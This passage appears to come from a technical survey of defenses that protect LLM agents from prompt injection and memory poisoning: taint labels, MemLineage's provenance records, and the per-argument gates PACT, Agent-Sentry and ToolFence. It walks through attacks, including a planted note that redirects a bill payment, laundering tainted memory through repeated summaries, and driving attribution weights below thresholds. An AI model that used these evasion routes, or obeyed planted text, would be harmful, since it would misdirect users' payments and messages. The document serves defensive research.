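A file is *tainted* if its contents came from outside, or if the model wrote it after reading untrusted text. An *exposed read* puts the file's text into the model's context. Ordinary code may still examine a tainted file and return something limited, such as an error code. Zha and Wang call this an *opaque read*. High-risk actions include sending messages, running commands and writing to trusted memory.

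RTW-A applies a different rule to each kind of data:

- The agent can't change the files that define its identity and policies while it is running.
- An agent with high-risk powers can't read a tainted file into its context.
- The agent may read new outside material, such as a web page, but then it needs approval for high-risk actions or loses them altogether. It regains these powers only in a fresh context or after a check outside the model.
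- Notes and summaries go into a store of candidates, which the program doesn't load automatically.

A proposed entry moves into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from a permitted source, has a permitted scope, carries limited authority and expires after a set time. The model can propose entries, but ordinary code decides whether to admit them. Free-form instructions, such as a rule about forwarding e-mail, don't fit the format.

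In the bill example, the sentence about Birch Services would stay among the candidates, and in January the agent would pay Alder Energy from the bill. But a record with separate fields for supplier and account number might fit the format, and then the condition on permitted sources would have to keep it out. If the agent did read the tainted sentence in January, it could no longer pay anyone, including Alder Energy, without approval. RTW-A is therefore close to whole-context taint with labels that outlast the session.

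Zha and Wang prove that the three-event sequence can't be completed. The program either keeps the tainted file out of a context with high-risk powers or lets the untrusted text in and removes those powers. The proof assumes that the program intercepts every exposed read and high-risk action, that labels persist across sessions and stay with a file if its path changes, that trusted files start from a verified state, and that the model can't remove labels. The formal condition is stricter than the program's rule because it forbids every exposed read of a file after a tainted write, while the program allows the read if the agent has given up its high-risk powers.

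There is little evidence on how much storing provenance with each memory entry interferes with ordinary work. In one framework, RTW-A stopped all the demonstrated attacks. Zha and Wang report that ordinary work continued, but they give no figures for completed tasks, denied actions or requests for approval.

### What MemLineage records

MemLineage, the system by Ouyang and Hou, leaves recall available and attaches an origin to each entry. It uses four trust levels, and higher numbers are less safe: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted entries and 3 for external. When the agent saves the sentence about Birch Services, the record contains:

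| Part of the record | In the bill example |
|---|---|
| Content | "Electricity payments go to Birch Services" |
| Writer | The agent |
| Hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the source data and of the context at the time of writing | Fingerprints of the note and of the December context |
| Trust level | 3, because of the note |
| Parents and their weights | The note, with a weight of 1 |
| Identifier, time and a random number | Unique to this entry |
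| Signature | The agent's, covering every other part |

The *parents* are earlier entries that may have influenced the new one, and a *weight* from 0 to 1 estimates how strongly. Following parents back from entry to entry gives the *lineage*. The graph of records can't contain a loop because an entry's parents must already exist when it is created.

The signature covers the trust level, so changing a label without the writer's private key invalidates the signature. NeuroTaint's saved labels have no such protection. MemLineage also adds each entry's hash to a Merkle log, a tree of hashes whose top value changes if anyone alters an older entry. Deleting an entry adds a marker and leaves the original hash in place, so the deletion remains visible. These measures don't help against an attacker who has stolen a key or taken over the program that runs the agent, and Ouyang and Hou exclude both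 cases.

When the agent retrieves an entry, MemLineage checks the signature and the log, and drops the entry if either check fails. Otherwise, it puts the text into the context between markers that show its trust level. The gate reads these markers in ordinary code and can refuse a sensitive call that relies on an entry at level 2 or 3. Separate rules for individual arguments determine which entries may supply a recipient or an amount.

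The gate is essential because telling the model that an entry is unreliable may have no effect. Leong prefixed each recalled entry with a warning that the memory was not validated, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1 each still carried out the attack in all 50 runs. When the system prompt banned following rules from memory, GPT-5.1 never carried out the attack, but GPT-4.1-mini still did in every run.

### How weights determine the label

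Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights. *Coarse attribution* gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1. Alternatively, a second language model judges how much each parent contributed to the new text. The third method adds up attention scores inside the model, which requires access to its internals. A parent counts as *strong* if its weight is above a threshold τ, and the new entry takes the worst trust level among its strong parents:

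trust(new entry) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with weight(p) > τ.

In the bill example, the note has trust level 3. With a weight of 1 and any threshold below 1, the December sentence also gets level 3. If the agent later uses that sentence in a longer summary of the user's household costs, the summary gets level 3 too.

Ouyang and Hou prove that this continues for any number of steps. Take a chain of entries, e₀ → e₁ → … → eₖ, in which e₀ has a trust level of at least 2 and every link has a weight above τ. Then eₖ also has a trust level of at least 2. The proof is by induction:

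1. With no links, the last entry is e₀, which has a level of at least 2 by assumption.
2. Suppose the result holds for eₖ₋₁. The link from eₖ₋₁ to eₖ is above the threshold, so eₖ₋₁ is one of the parents over which the rule takes the highest level. That level is therefore at least 2.

The theorem holds regardless of the entries' wording, so rewording alone can't remove the label. But the proof assumes, without establishing, that the record includes the right parents and that their weights stay above the threshold.

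The first assumption causes a difficulty. In the formal definition, every entry in the context is a possible parent, but the implementation that Ouyang and Hou describe keeps only the most recent set of retrieved results and links the next saved entry to those. Suppose the agent retrieves the note, then the bill, and then saves a summary of both. By that description, the record would list the bill as a parent and omit the note, even though both texts are still in the context. Keeping every result retrieved during the session would avoid this.

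### Losing the label over several steps

To study the second assumption, Ouyang and Hou consider a judge that becomes less confident with each rewording. The weight of link k is

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹.

The next table applies the rule to a chain that begins with an external entry.

| Link | Weight | Label with τ = 0.10 | Label with τ = 0.30 | Label with τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | External | External | External |
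| 2 | 0.630 | External | External | External |
| 3 | 0.441 | External | External | Trusted |
| 4 | 0.309 | External | External | Trusted |
| 5 | 0.216 | External | Trusted | Trusted |

With a threshold of 0.30, the label lasts for three steps but not five. A higher threshold makes the system less safe. At the fifth step, the entry goes directly from the least trusted level to the most trusted, and anything derived only from it also starts out trusted.

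Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.10 for chains of five steps, but under their formula any threshold below about 0.216 would keep the label. 0.10 was the highest value they tested below that limit, and the next was 0.30. They also write that any threshold above 0.30 loses the label at the fifth step, but the loss already begins at about 0.216. For chains of three steps they recommend at most 0.30, although any threshold below 0.441 would keep the label.

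These calculations depend on the assumed decline. The rule compares each weight with the threshold separately and doesn't multiply the weights along the chain. With a threshold of 0.30, the label would last forever if a judge gave every link a weight of 0.5, but would disappear at any link given a weight of 0.2, even if all the other weights were 1. A safe threshold therefore depends on the lowest weight that a real judge gives to a real parent, which Ouyang and Hou didn't measure.

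### Entries with no strong parent

An entry with no strong parent gets the label "trusted". Ouyang and Hou argue that the rule shouldn't assign an entry an untrusted ancestor without evidence. The default is also practical, because when the user tells the agent to remember something, the resulting entry has no parents, and the user will expect the agent to act on it later.

But the same default applies when an untrusted parent exists and the system has missed it. An attacker who gets the judge to score every parent low gets a trusted entry. Ouyang and Hou make this harder by passing the candidate texts to the judge as quoted data, telling it not to follow instructions in them and cutting each text to a fixed length. They acknowledge that some risk remains. Their handling of failed connections also seems to conflict with the default. If the program can't reach the judge, it assigns a low weight,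 which they describe as the safe choice, but under their rule a low weight removes the parent's label.

They tested three ways around the default settings, each with one scripted case, and a stricter setting for each:

| Weakness | Result with default settings | Stricter setting | Harmless workflows that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record omits the untrusted parent | The sensitive action runs | Deny sensitive actions based on entries without parents | 3 of 4 |
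| The untrusted parent has a weight of 0.20 and the threshold is 0.30 | The action runs | Pass on the label at any weight above zero | 4 of 4 |
| Five rewordings bring the last weight down to 0.216 and the threshold is 0.30 | The action runs | Use a lower threshold for summaries of summaries | 4 of 4 |

Each stricter setting stopped the corresponding attack. The first setting also blocks the workflow in which the user saves an instruction to send an e-mail and the agent carries it out in a later turn. The saved instruction has no parent, so the user would have to confirm the action again or link the instruction to a trusted entry. The last column comes from applying the rules to the four workflows on paper, so "one in four" isn't an estimate of how often users would notice the restriction. If an agent mainly acts on saved reminders, most of them could be blocked.

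Denying actions based on entries without parents would also miss an entry whose record lists a trusted parent but omits an untrusted one. In the earlier example, the record for the summary of the note and the bill lists only the bill as a parent, so the summary would pass.

### The attack tests

Ouyang and Hou's main test runs three configurations against three attacks. In the first attack, the attacker plants an entry without a registered signature. In the second, the planted text enters through a normal route, such as a tool result, and the agent signs it. In the third, called laundering, the attacker only plants material for the agent to summarize.

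| Defense | Unregistered entry | Entry signed by the agent | Laundered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

These results come from a fixed program without a language model. The paper reports them as attack success rates of 1.00 and 0.00, but each is the outcome of a scripted case that always ends the same way. They show that the parts of the system work together as intended and that signatures alone don't solve the problem.

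The main results also use coarse attribution, which ignores the weights and counts every retrieved entry as a full parent. This works like whole-context taint applied when an entry is written, but limited to the retrieved entries. MemLineage is still finer than a single label for the whole memory, because an entry that the agent wrote without retrieving anything untrusted stays trusted.

In the tests that vary the threshold, Ouyang and Hou replaced the model judge with a script that returned preset weights, such as the declining series above. They left the attention method for later work. The paper therefore has no evidence on how accurately any method identifies the entries that influenced a summary.

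Coarse attribution can cause label creep inside the memory. If 5% of stored entries are external, a summary of eight random entries has a 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, chance of being untrusted. If the agent later combines eight of those summaries, each based on different entries, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Real retrieval isn't random, but agents do summarize their own summaries, so a useful memory could become mostly untrusted. A reliable judge could slow this down, which is the purpose of the weights.

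### Two sessions and live models

A second scripted test spans two sessions. In the first, the agent retrieves a supplier's document and saves a summary under the user's name. In the second, it retrieves only the summary and tries to send an e-mail. With signatures alone, the summary appears trusted and has no recorded parent, so the e-mail goes out. MemLineage links the summary to the document and blocks the e-mail. A version that applies one label to the whole context and saves it with the summary also blocks the e-mail, so the essential step in this test is storing a label with the summary.

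Ouyang and Hou repeated this workflow with three hosted models. The table shows how often the unwanted e-mail went out, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | No defense | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% of 20 trials (11–47%) | 0% (0–16%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% of 10 trials (6–51%) | 0% (0–28%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% |

The intervals for the defended and undefended agents overlap, so the trials are too small to measure the improvement. Because GPT-5.2 never attempted the call, its result gives no information about the gate. The stronger argument for MemLineage is that the gate is ordinary code and blocks the call whenever the label is right. The trials mainly confirm that the mechanism also works when a real model writes the summary.

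In another live test, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out none of the three memory attacks even without a defense. The user's request was only "any query", which gave the model no reason to act. As in Leong's experiment with drafts, the undefended agent looked safe because the final request didn't call for a sensitive action.

Ouyang and Hou also connected MemLineage's gate to AgentDojo and ran six banking cases. Without the gate, the agent carried out the attack in one case, and in all six when they set it up to treat records in tool output as trusted instructions. With the gate, no attack succeeded in either setup. But AgentDojo has no tasks that depend on memory from an earlier session, so these runs test the gate and not the lineage. Wang and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks in their survey tests a complete chain of provenance, and that few systems report records that would reveal tampering.

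### Overhead

The record-keeping is fast. In Ouyang and Hou's measurements, writing an entry took a median of 0.21 milliseconds, and checking and labeling eight retrieved entries took 0.72 milliseconds. Signatures took up most of the checking time, while applying the trust rule to eight parents took about a thousandth of a millisecond. A call to a large hosted model takes between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, so users wouldn't notice the added time.

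Larger stores may be slower. Producing a proof that an entry is in the log took 0.016 milliseconds with 16 entries and 0.30 milliseconds with 256. Ouyang and Hou say that this time grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so it should have doubled over that range. Instead, it grew about 18-fold, while the number of entries grew 16-fold. If the implementation kept scaling this way, a proof would take more than 0.1 seconds in a log of 100,000 entries. The timings also leave out the model judge, which would add a call to a small model every time the agent saves something.

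## Checking where each tool argument came from

A correct label on a memory entry or a web page doesn't settle what that text may influence. In the earlier example of a web page summarized and e-mailed to a manager, the page may fill the body but not choose the recipient. Fan and colleagues prove that a gate with one rule for the whole call can't enforce this, by comparing two calls to the same e-mail tool:

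| Call | Source of the recipient | Source of the body | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's task | User | Web page | Allow |
| The attack | Web page | Web page | Deny |

Both calls contain text from the web page. If a gate applies one rule to the whole call, denying untrusted arguments blocks the user's task, and allowing them lets the e-mail go to the attacker. A gate with a separate rule for each argument can require that the recipient come from the user and accept a body from any source.

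Fan and colleagues describe FIDES and CaMeL as whole-call gates, which is only partly right, because both can label arguments separately.

### Roles and contracts in PACT

Fan and colleagues built PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts) to check each argument separately. It gives every argument a *role*, which describes what the argument controls, and each role has a default requirement.

| Role | Typical arguments | Default requirement |
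|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, account, web address, file path | At least as trusted as user input |
| Command | Shell command, database change | User input or a trusted constant, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access key | A trusted constant |
| Content | Message body, summary, report | External text allowed |
| Selector | Object identifier, filter, search term | Depends on the tool |
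| Control | A flag such as "overwrite" | A cautious default |

A tool's *contract* lists the role of each argument, the minimum trust it needs, any sources it must not come from and any checks that have to happen first. It also specifies how to label the tool's output. The gate runs a call only if every argument v meets three conditions:

- trust(v) ≥ the minimum trust for that argument;
- sources(v) ∩ forbidden sources = ∅;
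- every required check is complete.

The second condition catches text that has passed through another tool. If a tool reformats a web page, the result may count as tool output, which ranks above external content. But its source list still includes the web page, so a contract that forbids web pages as a source rejects it.

In the bill example, the recipient in `pay(recipient, amount)` is a target. The name Birch Services comes from a stranger's note, so the gate denies that payment. With the default settings, it also denies the payment to Alder Energy, because PACT labels retrieved files as external. Even the output of an internal tool ranks below user input.

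A designer can solve this by giving the user's checked bills a higher label. Alternatively, the contract can accept a *certificate* from a trusted procedure, such as user confirmation. A certificate waives one failed condition for particular roles and sets a maximum trust level. For example, the user could confirm Alder Energy as the recipient without making the rest of the bill trusted.

The amount also needs a suitable role. PACT's list of typical arguments doesn't include amounts, and if a designer treated them as content, the note could change 120 euros to 12,000.

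### Matching a value to its source

The contract is useful only if the gate knows where each value came from. Instead of giving every argument the label of the whole context, PACT uses a *resolver*, which compares each argument with earlier text and stops at the first step that applies:

1. If the value exactly matches a user input or a trusted constant, it gets that label.
2. If it exactly matches a field or an object identifier in an earlier tool result, it gets the label of that field or object.
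3. If it is clearly a transformed version of known data, it gets the merged label of that data.
4. If the source is still unclear and the argument's role directs the agent's authority, as a target or a command does, it gets a low-trust label.
5. For any other argument, a language model estimates the source. If its confidence is low, the value gets a cautious label.

The fourth step makes the resolver deny by default when it can't trace an argument to a source. If the model writes an account number that doesn't appear in any earlier text, the gate treats the number as untrusted.

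An exact match can still identify the wrong source. Suppose the user writes, "Pay the electricity bill, and check whether Birch Services has refunded me." If the note causes the model to pay Birch Services, the recipient gets the label for user input because the name appears in the user's message. Short values such as "120" can also match several texts by coincidence. The check still restricts an attacker, because an account number that appears only in the note will fail.

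The automatic version of PACT also has to assign the roles. It drafts a contract from the tool's name, description and argument names. Some names are ambiguous. For example, `query` can be a harmless search term in one tool and a command that changes a database in another. Fan and colleagues tested the automatic system on 20 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect tools to agents. It assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4% of the time.

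### Results with perfect provenance

To test the rules separately from the resolver, Fan and colleagues gave PACT the correct source of every value in 17 scenarios involving e-mail, messaging, files, code, calendars and other services. Judging by the error counts, nine scenarios were harmless and eight were attacks. PACT made the right decision in all 17. A simplified version of CaMeL blocked every attack but also blocked six of the nine harmless actions. A simplified version of FIDES blocked three harmless actions and missed five attacks.

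PACT also made no errors in 180 further tests, including 30 that the researchers generated after finalizing the contracts. These results confirm that the rules work as intended, but they are weak evidence of how well PACT would perform in practice. The researchers designed the scenarios to require different rules for different arguments and supplied the information that a deployed system would have to infer.

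A related test varied how detailed the contracts were. PACT allowed 8.3% of harmless actions when every argument had to be a trusted constant, 58.3% when all of a tool's arguments shared a less strict threshold, and 100% when each role had its own threshold. It stopped every attack at all three levels.

### Results with the automatic resolver

Fan and colleagues then ran the automatic system on AgentDojo with all 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. The next table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column gives a number of attacks, calculated from the reported security of the undefended agent.

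| Model | No defense | CaMeL | PACT | Attacks that failed without a defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 25 of 27 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8 | 29.9 | 45.4 | 24 of 27 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4 | 29.9 | 38.1 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | 28.9 | 42.3 | 26 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 30.9 | 46.4 | 24 of 27 |

PACT completed 7 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL and 2 to 15 points fewer than the agent with no defense. Mistakes in assigning roles caused false denials, while mistakes about sources mainly affected tasks that send web content by e-mail.

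The evidence on security is much weaker. According to the results table, PACT stopped every attack on all five models, but only one to three attacks per model had succeeded without it. Even with no successes in 27 attempts, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 12%. The paper also reports PACT's security on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus inconsistently, as 96.3% (26 of 27) in the text and 100% in the table.

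The PACT experiment also included a version of FIDES, which stopped no more attacks than the undefended agent on any model. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, the FIDES gate stopped every real injection. The PACT version probably left out something essential, so its results shouldn't count against the original design.

Fan and colleagues also used PACT with 15 tools for seven days, after 75 minutes of work on the contracts. It blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls. This is encouraging for routine work, but the AgentDojo results show that tasks are much harder when their instructions or recipients come from files.

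### What roles and source histories contribute

In a controlled test, removing the roles reduced the share of harmless actions that PACT allowed from 100% to 40% and didn't affect security. With the roles in place but the record of earlier sources removed, PACT allowed every harmless action and stopped only 80% of attacks, because untrusted text looked safer after another tool had processed it.

The corresponding AgentDojo test is less convincing. Under a strict rule that required every argument to be as trusted as user input, the agent completed 14.4% of its tasks and stopped all the attacks. Under a permissive rule that allowed every argument to be external, it completed 18.6% and stopped 92.6%. With roles, it completed 18.6% and stopped 96.3%, which amounts to four more tasks than under the strict rule and one more stopped attack than under the permissive one.

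Systematic errors in the roles do the most damage. In a simulation with 10% of roles wrong at random, PACT allowed 95.5% of harmless actions and stopped 94.5% of attacks. It stopped only 40% when Fan and colleagues labeled every target as content. A naming rule that overlooks every field called "payee" could therefore be worse than many scattered mistakes.

### Replacing the attacker's value

In MemLineage, the memory system by Ouyang and Hou, a policy similarly lists the kinds of source that may supply each sensitive argument. For example, a trusted bill or a new request from the user may supply the recipient of a payment, but an external to-do item may not, even if it is in the context.

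When an argument has the wrong source, the gate can deny the call, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the model try again, which MemLineage calls *strip and retry*. The most unusual option is *authority repair*, in which the gate substitutes a value for the same argument from a trusted source, if there is one, and records both sources in an audit log. In the bill example, if the model requests a payment of 120 euros to Birch Services, the gate changes the recipient to Alder Energy, as named in the bill, and keeps the amount. If the only evidence is external, the gate denies the payment.

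Authority repair can complete a task that denial would stop, but it assumes that the user wanted some version of the call. If the user had asked only for a summary of recent spending and the note made the model attempt a payment, changing the recipient would still produce a payment nobody had requested, so the right response would be to deny the call.

Ouyang and Hou used GPT-5.3-Codex to compare these options on the six AgentDojo banking cases mentioned earlier, which combine three user tasks with two attacker goals. The credulous agent in the table treats records in tool output as trusted instructions. For that agent, they also made the planted text look like an executable payment record.

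| Response to an unauthorized value | Ordinary agent: attacks carried out | Ordinary agent: user tasks completed | Credulous agent: attacks carried out | Credulous agent: user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 or 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Strip and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Authority repair | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

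The paper's evaluation gives 4 of 6 for denial with the ordinary agent, but its discussion gives 2 of 6. Authority repair therefore gains one task over denial by the first figure and three by the second. With either figure, six cases are too few to rank the options reliably.

Strip and retry was inefficient because the ordinary agent kept requesting the same payment, and the gate blocked about 31 calls over the six cases. With authority repair, the gate blocked two calls and corrected two.

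The test also made authority repair easier than it would be in practice. AgentDojo doesn't label trusted invoices, so Ouyang and Hou took the correct recipient and amount from the benchmark's answers. They suggest that a real system could use authenticated invoice records from a bank or a trusted contact list. The results show that substitution works when the gate already has the right value, but they don't show how often a gate could find that value. The same limitation applies to a scripted comparison in which argument rules recovered 9 of 13 actions that a whole-context gate denied.

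### Agent-Sentry and ToolFence

PACT needs contracts that describe what each argument does. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and two colleagues, 2026) instead learns its rules from an agent's earlier runs, and *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) derives new rules from each user request.

| | Agent-Sentry | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | The sources of each argument, as reported by the agent's model, and the sequence of tool calls | The permitted tools, the required value or source of each sensitive argument, and the number of uses left |
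| Who decides | A classifier or a set of rules, then a list of known values, then a language model | Ordinary code, with a language model for steps missing from the original rules |
| What the main test measured | Decisions on recorded runs | Tasks and attacks completed by running agents |

#### Learning from earlier runs

Agent-Sentry adds fields to each tool's description where the model must state where an argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The program removes these fields before the tool runs. A hijacked model could give false answers, so the system checks some of them. For example, if the model attributes an account number to the user, the system looks for that number in the untrusted text. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that such checks reduce but do not eliminate the dependence on the model's report.

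A proposed action then goes through up to three stages:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that the action is malicious from 17 features, such as the order of the calls and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. It allows the action below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above and otherwise passes it on. A second version of the system replaces the classifier with rules built from 11 hand-written tests.
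2. Ordinary code compares recipients, accounts and similar values with those in earlier harmless runs. It allows the action if the values are familiar and come from trusted sources.
3. A language model compares any remaining action with the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources.

The version with hand-written tests allows an action if none of its rules applies, so an attack with an unfamiliar pattern could pass the first stage without any further check. PACT's resolver instead assigns a low-trust label when it can't identify a recipient's source.

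The language model in the third stage looks for values that come from commands or claims of authority. It would probably reject an account number that follows the words "use this account instead". Sequeira and Iqbal say the model won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks normal and contains the attacker's account number. A note that simply lists Birch Services as the electricity company might get through for the same reason.

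The main test used 5,380 recorded runs, most of them based on tasks that a language model had generated. The classifier version allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks, and only 3.1% of its decisions needed the language model. On recorded runs of the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, the results were worse:

| Version and test | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
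|---|---|---|
| Classifier, trained only on the generated tasks | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Classifier, tested on runs left out of its training | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Rules, fitted only to the generated tasks | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Rules, tested on runs left out of the fitting | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Rules, fitted and tested on the same runs | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The abstract reports the last row, but the row above it better indicates how the rules would perform on new runs of the same tasks.

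Scores are lower on the original tasks, plausibly because users in those tasks often delegate everything to a file, as in "read the file and pay the bill". Even the correct recipient then comes from an untrusted source. In the generated tasks, most users state at least one sensitive detail themselves. Sequeira and Iqbal consider this more realistic, but it also makes the legitimate source easier to recognize.

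Agent-Sentry's figure isn't comparable with PACT's utility, because it is the share of recorded harmless runs that Agent-Sentry would have allowed, while PACT's utility is the share of tasks that a live agent completed.

#### Writing rules for each request

ToolFence sets its rules before the agent reads any outside data. A separate language model receives only the user's request and reviewed descriptions of the tools, and it lists the actions that the task permits. ToolFence calls these permissions *capabilities*, although they differ from CaMeL's capabilities, which are tags on data. Each one specifies a tool, its effect and usually a maximum number of uses, and treats every argument in one of three ways:

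- A *sensitive* argument must equal an exact value in the user's request or a trusted record.
- A *derived* argument must match a specified field in the result of a specified tool.
- A *free* argument can have any value.

For the electricity bill, the rules could permit only one payment, with the recipient and amount taken from the bill file. The note naming Birch Services comes from the list of transfers, so ordinary code would reject Birch Services as the recipient. It would also reject a second payment to Alder Energy, because only one is allowed. PACT doesn't cover the repeated payment, since every argument would have an acceptable source.

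If the task needs a step that the original rules omit, another language model reviews the proposed action and can approve a new permission. The agent then requests the action again, and ordinary code checks the values, the stage of the task and how many uses the permission has left. ToolFence can reuse the structure of an approved permission in later sessions without reusing its values, which halved the number of reviews in one test. But the reviewing model can make mistakes, so the deterministic check is only as strict as the permissions the two language models create.

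Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo with 609 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. In 85 of them, the attack uses the same tool as the user's task, as in the bill example. With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, averaged over six ways of wording the attack. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.3% of its tasks with ToolFence, 66.3% with no defense and 43.1% with CaMeL. On the timed tasks, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

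Other attacks were harder to stop. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, the attack success rate with the same model fell from 76.3% to 29.4%. On MCPTox, which plants instructions in tool descriptions, it fell from 38.1% to 6.1%. So even if no attack succeeds on AgentDojo, an attacker may still find another way to steer the agent.

### Trusted but unauthorized values

A value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong for the user's request. Suppose the user has saved and checked an electricity bill from Alder Energy and a bill from Cedar Water. The user asks the agent to pay the electricity bill, but a stranger's note claims that Cedar Water now collects electricity payments, and the model requests a payment to Cedar Water. A contract that checks only whether the recipient's name comes from a trusted source accepts it, because the name appears in a trusted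 file.

The attacker can't introduce a new account this way, but can choose among accounts that the system already trusts. This is more serious when the trusted source is an address book. A former colleague still listed there could plant an instruction to send her a confidential document, and her address would pass the source check.

Sequeira and Iqbal found a similar conflict in the workspace tasks of their benchmark. Lily White is a legitimate recipient in some tasks. In others, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and an attacker plants an instruction to e-mail her. A fixed list of approved addresses either permits the attack by including her or blocks the legitimate tasks by excluding her. Agent-Sentry stops the attack by using a language model to check the e-mail against the user's request, which didn't call for one. Its decision takes into account the request as well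 as the source of the address, but it relies on the model's judgement.

Authority repair has the same difficulty. If Alder Energy and Cedar Water are both trusted recipients, the label "trusted bill" doesn't identify which bill the user meant, so the gate can't use it to choose a replacement for the attacker's value.

ToolFence narrows the choice by tying each permission to one task. If the rules allow only a recipient from the electricity bill, the agent can't pay Cedar Water, even though Cedar Water's own bill is trusted. In an example from Li and colleagues, the agent can't use a verification code for one order to confirm another. An approval the agent remembers from an earlier task doesn't authorize a new action either.

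This works only if the request determines the right source. "Pay the bill" doesn't identify one when several bills are waiting, and Sequeira and Iqbal exclude such ambiguous requests from Agent-Sentry's intended scope. The source also has to be precise enough to separate the right value from one an attacker added. If the electricity bill is a text file in which an attacker has added a second account number, both numbers appear in the file specified in the rule. The tool would have to return the verified account number as a separate field, or the user would have to confirm the number before the payment.

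## What the security guarantees cover

A payment to Cedar Water can pass a source check even though the user wanted to pay Alder Energy. Whether this is a security failure depends on what the system guarantees. Most guarantees concern how information flows, and they come in a strong and a weak form. Researchers first defined both forms for secrets in ordinary programs.

### Non-interference and explicit secrecy

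Both definitions compare two situations that differ only in their secrets. Costa and colleagues write d for all the data that the agent's tools can read or change, and classify each item as public or secret. Two versions of the data, d₁ and d₂, are *low-equivalent*, written d₁ ≈ d₂, if every public item has the same value in both. An attacker who sees only public items can't tell such versions apart.

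*Non-interference* requires that secrets make no difference to anything the attacker can see. If A(d) is the data after the agent has finished a task that started from d, then

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies A(d₁) ≈ A(d₂).

*Explicit secrecy* is weaker. Let g be the function that repeats the steps the agent took when it started from d₁, whatever data it is applied to. For every d₂ ≈ d₁, the definition requires

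g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

When the agent starts from d₂, it may choose different steps under non-interference, but under explicit secrecy the steps stay the same and only the data changes.

Suppose the user tells the agent, "If my balance is below 200 euros, send Dana the message 'Let's cook at home tonight.'" The balance is secret, but Dana knows about the instruction.

| | Balance of 150 euros | Balance of 900 euros |
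|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Sends the message | Sends nothing |
| What Dana sees if the agent chooses its own steps | The message | Nothing |
| What Dana sees if the agent repeats the steps from the first run | The message | The same message |

The message contains no secret text, and repeating the same steps with any other balance produces the same message, so explicit secrecy holds. Non-interference fails because Dana can tell whether the balance is below 200 euros. This is an implicit flow, in which a secret determines whether something happens.

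*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) uses an intermediate definition, *observable secrecy*, which keeps the condition but removes the branch that the program didn't take. With a balance of 150 euros, the remaining program still sends the message only if the balance is low, so this counts as a leak. With 900 euros, the branch containing the message is removed, so nothing counts as a leak, although Dana can learn just as much from the absence of a message.

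The published formula for explicit secrecy misses secrets that the model copies into a message, because Costa and colleagues treat the message history as part of the program, not as part of the data d. If the model had copied the balance into its message to Dana, g would contain the copied figure and send it for every d₂, so the formula would accept the run. The labels would still catch this leak, because the message would inherit the balance's label. The formula does detect copying inside a tool, such as a call that copies a private file into a public folder.

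The definition also assumes the model is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. It does not cover what an attacker could learn from the timing of calls or the size of network packets.

### Why non-interference is too strict for agents

Costa and colleagues judge non-interference too restrictive because enforcing it would essentially bar the agent from calling any tool that may write public data once a tool may have read a secret. Suppose the user says, "Pay the electricity bill if there's enough money in the account." When the payment arrives, Alder Energy learns that the balance was at least 120 euros. Few users would mind, but non-interference forbids the payment. Explicit secrecy allows it, and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, made the same compromise.

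A single context label can be stricter than explicit secrecy. Once the model has read the balance, its message to Dana carries the balance's label, and a strict confidentiality gate blocks it because Dana may not read the balance. Dana sees nothing in either case. However, information about the balance can still leak through calls that the gate allows as harmless. Costa and colleagues point out that a web search can have publicly visible effects, such as changing a site's visitor statistics. If the agent opens a page only when the balance is low, the site's owner may be able to notice the visit.

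Some later work does prove non-interference under stated conditions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents. Its guarantee holds for any plan that endorses no untrusted data, even if an attacker fully controls the model that writes the plan. The developer still has to label sources correctly and keep a check in front of every sensitive tool. Untrusted data can pass those checks once a plan endorses it, which is how both successful attacks in the paper's tests worked.

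*PACE* (2026) considers code that processes private data for an agent. Even if a verifier has shown that the code's output never depends on the private data, the paper's proof still requires the model to choose the code's other inputs independently of that data. This amounts to non-interference of the model itself, which verifying the code can't establish.

### Integrity and confidentiality are separate guarantees

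The same definitions work for integrity if "untrusted" replaces "secret" and "trusted" replaces "public". The two situations then differ only in what strangers have written, and integrity holds if trusted outcomes stay the same.

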